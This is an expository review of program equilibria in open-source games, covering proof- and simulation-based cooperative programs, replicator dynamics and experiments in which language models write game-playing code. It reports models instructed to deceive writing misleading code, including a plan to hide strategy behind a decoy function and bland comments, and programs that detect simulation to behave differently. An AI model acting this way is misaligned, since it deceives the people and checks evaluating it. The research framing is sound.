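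A defector can exploit this program slightly. With ε at 0.05, the program cooperates with an unconditional defector in 5 per cent of games, so it averages 0.95 and the defector averages 1.2. That is still much less than the 3 the defector would earn by cooperating. More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability q earns

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q²

With these payoffs, q = 1 is the best choice whenever ε is at most one third, so two copies of the program form an equilibrium.

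This assumes that the opponent's program finishes running and behaves the same in simulation as in the match. An opponent that could detect the simulation could cooperate there, then defect in the match and earn 5. The self-copying programs that detected Ofria's test environment did something similar.

Another problem with the method is that the programs may never finish running when there are more than two players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) addresses this problem. With three players, each program has to run two others, so each run leads to 2(1 − ε) further runs on average. If ε is below one half, the number of runs can grow forever.

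| Program | Which opponents get cooperation | Can a defector exploit it? | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy | Only identical text | No | The players agree on the text in advance |
| DUPOC | Any program it can prove cooperates with it | No | The proof system is sound; cooperation also needs a large k |
| Simulation | Those that cooperate with it, and others with probability ε | Slightly | Simulations finish and match real play; there are two players |

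Different kinds of programs can also cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the simulating program and a proof-based FairBot form a cooperative equilibrium. The exact-copy program defects against both.

### Which programs spread

With so many equilibria, the process by which players choose programs matters a great deal. One common model is replicator dynamics, in which programs that earn more than average become more common. If xᵢ is the share of the population that uses program i, and A is the table of payoffs, then xᵢ changes at the rate

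dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · [ (Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx ]

Here (Ax)ᵢ is program i's average payoff against a random member of the population, and xᵀAx is the average payoff of the whole population.

Suppose a share x of the population uses DUPOC and everyone else always defects. DUPOC earns 3 against itself and 1 against defectors, an average of 1 + 2x, while defectors always earn 1. The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x). Any positive share of DUPOC therefore grows until it takes over, although growth is very slow while x is small. If x is 0, everyone keeps defecting.

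It is harder for the simulating program to become established because it loses a little to defectors. With ε at 0.05, it grows only if it makes up more than about 2.7 per cent of the population, and dies out below that share.

Duclaux and colleagues ran these dynamics on eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, and programs that always cooperate or always defect. They used payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The eight programs have equilibria with full cooperation, full defection and partial cooperation, but all 1,000 randomly drawn starting populations reached full cooperation.

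In 955 of the runs, DUPOC ended up sharing the population with unconditional cooperators and a third cooperative program. The unconditional cooperators survive because no remaining program exploits them, but only DUPOC keeps defectors out. If the population contained only DUPOC and unconditional cooperators, the unconditional cooperators could make up at most two thirds of it. Above that share, a defector would earn more than the 2 that everyone else gets.

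The result depends somewhat on which programs are available. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs, one designed to cooperate with everyone except DUPOC and the other with everyone except CUPOD, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. With the original eight programs and the opposite assumption about the unsolved proof-length problem, the figure was 95.9 per cent. The random starting populations included some of every program. Real players may never think of DUPOC, and the dynamics can't introduce a program that nobody uses.

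Duclaux and colleagues then gave each program only partial information, in the form of probabilities for which of the eight programs it faced. A program cooperated if the probability that its opponent was one it would cooperate with met a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, full cooperation first appeared when signals based on the opponent's behavior removed 48 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. When the threshold was certainty, full cooperation required full disclosure.

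They also proved that information about the opponent isn't useful unless it would reveal a betrayal. If each player can always change its move without changing what the other sees, the program equilibria without randomization produce exactly the same outcomes as the ordinary equilibria.

### Language models in open-source games

Theorists wrote all these programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write them instead. They first tested whether models could understand such code, using 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right for 88 per cent of programs, and for 84 per cent after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. But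 none of these predictions required reasoning about two programs that read each other.

In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi-K2 played ten meta-rounds. Each meta-round worked like this:

1. Each model sees the history so far and the opponent's program from the previous meta-round.
2. It writes a plan in words, then turns the plan into a Python program.
3. The two programs play a match. Each receives the other's current source code and can analyze it while playing.

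The models therefore had two ways to use disclosure. They could respond to the opponent's last program when writing a new one, or write a program that reads the opponent's current code during the match.

One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated for ten rounds per match. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by collecting only coins of their own color.

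Each model received one of three instructions. Payoff maximizers only had to maximize their score. Cooperative models had to maximize their score as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but could defend themselves. Deceptive models could mislead the opponent, including through how they wrote their code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the experiment ten times.

### From reading code to reacting between matches

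Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measure how much a program uses its opponent's code during a match. They mark the input that contains the code and trace it through the program's variables, function calls and conditions. A program scores high if many of its steps depend on the opponent's code, and low if it uses only past moves.

In both games, the score was highest in the first meta-round and then dropped sharply. The models still responded to each other, but mostly between matches. GPT-4o, used as a judge, classified only 9.9 per cent of the programs in meta-rounds two to ten as independent of the opponent's previous program. This is limited evidence that the models adapted spontaneously, because they were prompted to begin by analyzing that program.

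In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also got simpler as the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, the programs generally became more complex.

The judge found clear differences between models given the three instructions. Cooperative models mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive models tried to exploit weaknesses most often, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead. Payoff maximizers mixed defence and exploitation.

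One deceptive model's plan was to predict a Coin Game opponent's next step and choose the best reply, while hiding this behind a decoy function and harmless-sounding comments. The finished program contained neither the decoy nor any comments. It seems to swap the two coins when predicting the opponent's step, so it would have predicted a move toward the wrong one.

### Results by pairing

All three types generally earned the most when paired with a cooperative model. Payoff maximizers did best in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied by pairing. Deceptive models and payoff maximizers both took moderate advantage of cooperative models. Deceptive models didn't do much better than their opponents, despite their instructions.

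Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoffs for the three types into the replicator equation. (They omit the square brackets when they print it, and without them the equation would give a type with no members a negative share.) In the Coin Game, payoff maximizers took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative models and a population of deceptive models were both stable, so the starting mixture determined which type took over.

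They suggest that cooperation survives in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to write, whereas a cooperative Coin Game program also has to handle movement and distance. That is plausible, but the payoffs come from a single language model and ten runs per pairing. The dynamics are calculated as if the average payoffs were exact, and a small error in one could make a stable population unstable.

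### Are these approximate program equilibria?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the results as "approximate program equilibria", which requires that no program could earn much more than the ones the models submitted. The replicator analysis compares only three instructions, so it can't rule out a better program that none of the three produced. For example, under replicator dynamics, a population where everyone plays rock keeps playing rock, even though paper would win every game.

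Each type in the analysis is a language model with an instruction, not a program, and it writes different programs as the opponent changes. Duclaux and colleagues' evidence is stronger on this point, because they checked every deviation within a fixed set of programs and state that their equilibria hold only for that set. When DUPOC plays itself, soundness rules out a profitable deviation to any program at all.

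If both players submit tit-for-tat in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each earns 30. A program that plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defects earns 32 against tit-for-tat, and the models knew the number of rounds. Two copies of tit-for-tat are therefore not an exact equilibrium, though they might reasonably count as an approximate one, since the possible gain is 2 points on 30. A program that read its opponent's code could remove this incentive by refusing to cooperate with an opponent that would defect in the last round, but by then the models' programs had largely stopped reading code during matches.

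A direct test would be to freeze the final pair of programs, search for the best reply to each, and report how much each reply gains. As with the Go attackers, failing to find a better reply would prove little, but finding one would show how far the pair is from equilibrium.

In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 for programs that cooperate with similar programs, without requiring identical text. Two copies of the model each wrote a program independently, and the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves over ten runs. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. This suggests that models can avoid the fragility of programs that cooperate only with exact copies. However, the prompt also included advice to cooperate at first and fall back on something like tit-for-tat, which could produce the same results without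 either program reading the other's code.

### What iterated best response selects

Replicator dynamics change the population gradually, but language models can replace a whole program at once. If the players keep writing best responses to each other's visible code, the outcome depends on their starting programs and when each player updates.

Two players might submit programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves but differ from each other by a single space. If one player updates first, its best response is to copy the other's program, and both cooperate from then on. If both update at the same time, each adopts the other's old program, so the programs still don't match and the players keep swapping them and defecting forever. The two copies of Kimi-K2 also rewrote their programs simultaneously, but nothing suggests that they got stuck this way.

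Suppose one player always defects. Any program that defects in reply is a best response, whether it defects against everyone or only against defectors. If the optimizer chooses another unconditional defector, neither player has a reason to change. If it chooses DUPOC, the first player's best response is a program that provably cooperates with DUPOC, and both players then cooperate. The optimizer's choice among equally good replies therefore determines which equilibrium the players reach.

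The order of updates can also favor one player. Suppose the two drivers who prefer different sides of the road each start on their own preferred side. Whoever updates first switches to the other's side and ends up in the equilibrium they like less. By contrast, a driver who committed first got their preferred side.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, tested alternating updates with o4-mini. At each step, the model sees one agent's code and rewrites the other agent's program, using errors and results from test games to improve it. One task was the climbing game, in which both players receive the same payoff:

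| | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| b | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 6 | 5 |

With exact best responses, the players reach 11 only if the column player starts with a. If it starts with b, the row player also chooses b, and neither then switches, so they end up with 7. If it starts with c, the row player chooses c, the column player moves to b, and the row player follows, which also leaves them with 7. Lin and colleagues' agents reached 11 immediately, so either the column player started with a or the agents must have done something other than best-respond to an arbitrary starting policy, such as identifying the best joint outcome from the payoff table.

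The agents also found the best outcome in two other small coordination games. In a harder task, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, results varied widely and got worse in later steps. The method returns the pair of programs with the highest combined payoff at any step, and in that task the pair came from the 16th step. This works when the agents share an interest, as they did in all four tasks, but agents with conflicting interests may not agree on which pair to keep.

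Lin and colleagues describe their method as a search for program equilibria, but the finished programs don't read each other's code. Only the language model reads the code, while it is writing the programs. The best outcomes in their coordination games are also ordinary Nash equilibria, so the results don't show that disclosure made new outcomes possible.

In *Learning in Two-Player Games Between Transparent Opponents* (Hutter, 2020), learners that could predict each other's moves and anticipate each other's updates reached mutual cooperation in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They had much more trouble in chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, and sometimes both ended up with the worst outcome. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite the paper as showing that transparent reinforcement learners do not converge to cooperative equilibria, which describes only part of its results.
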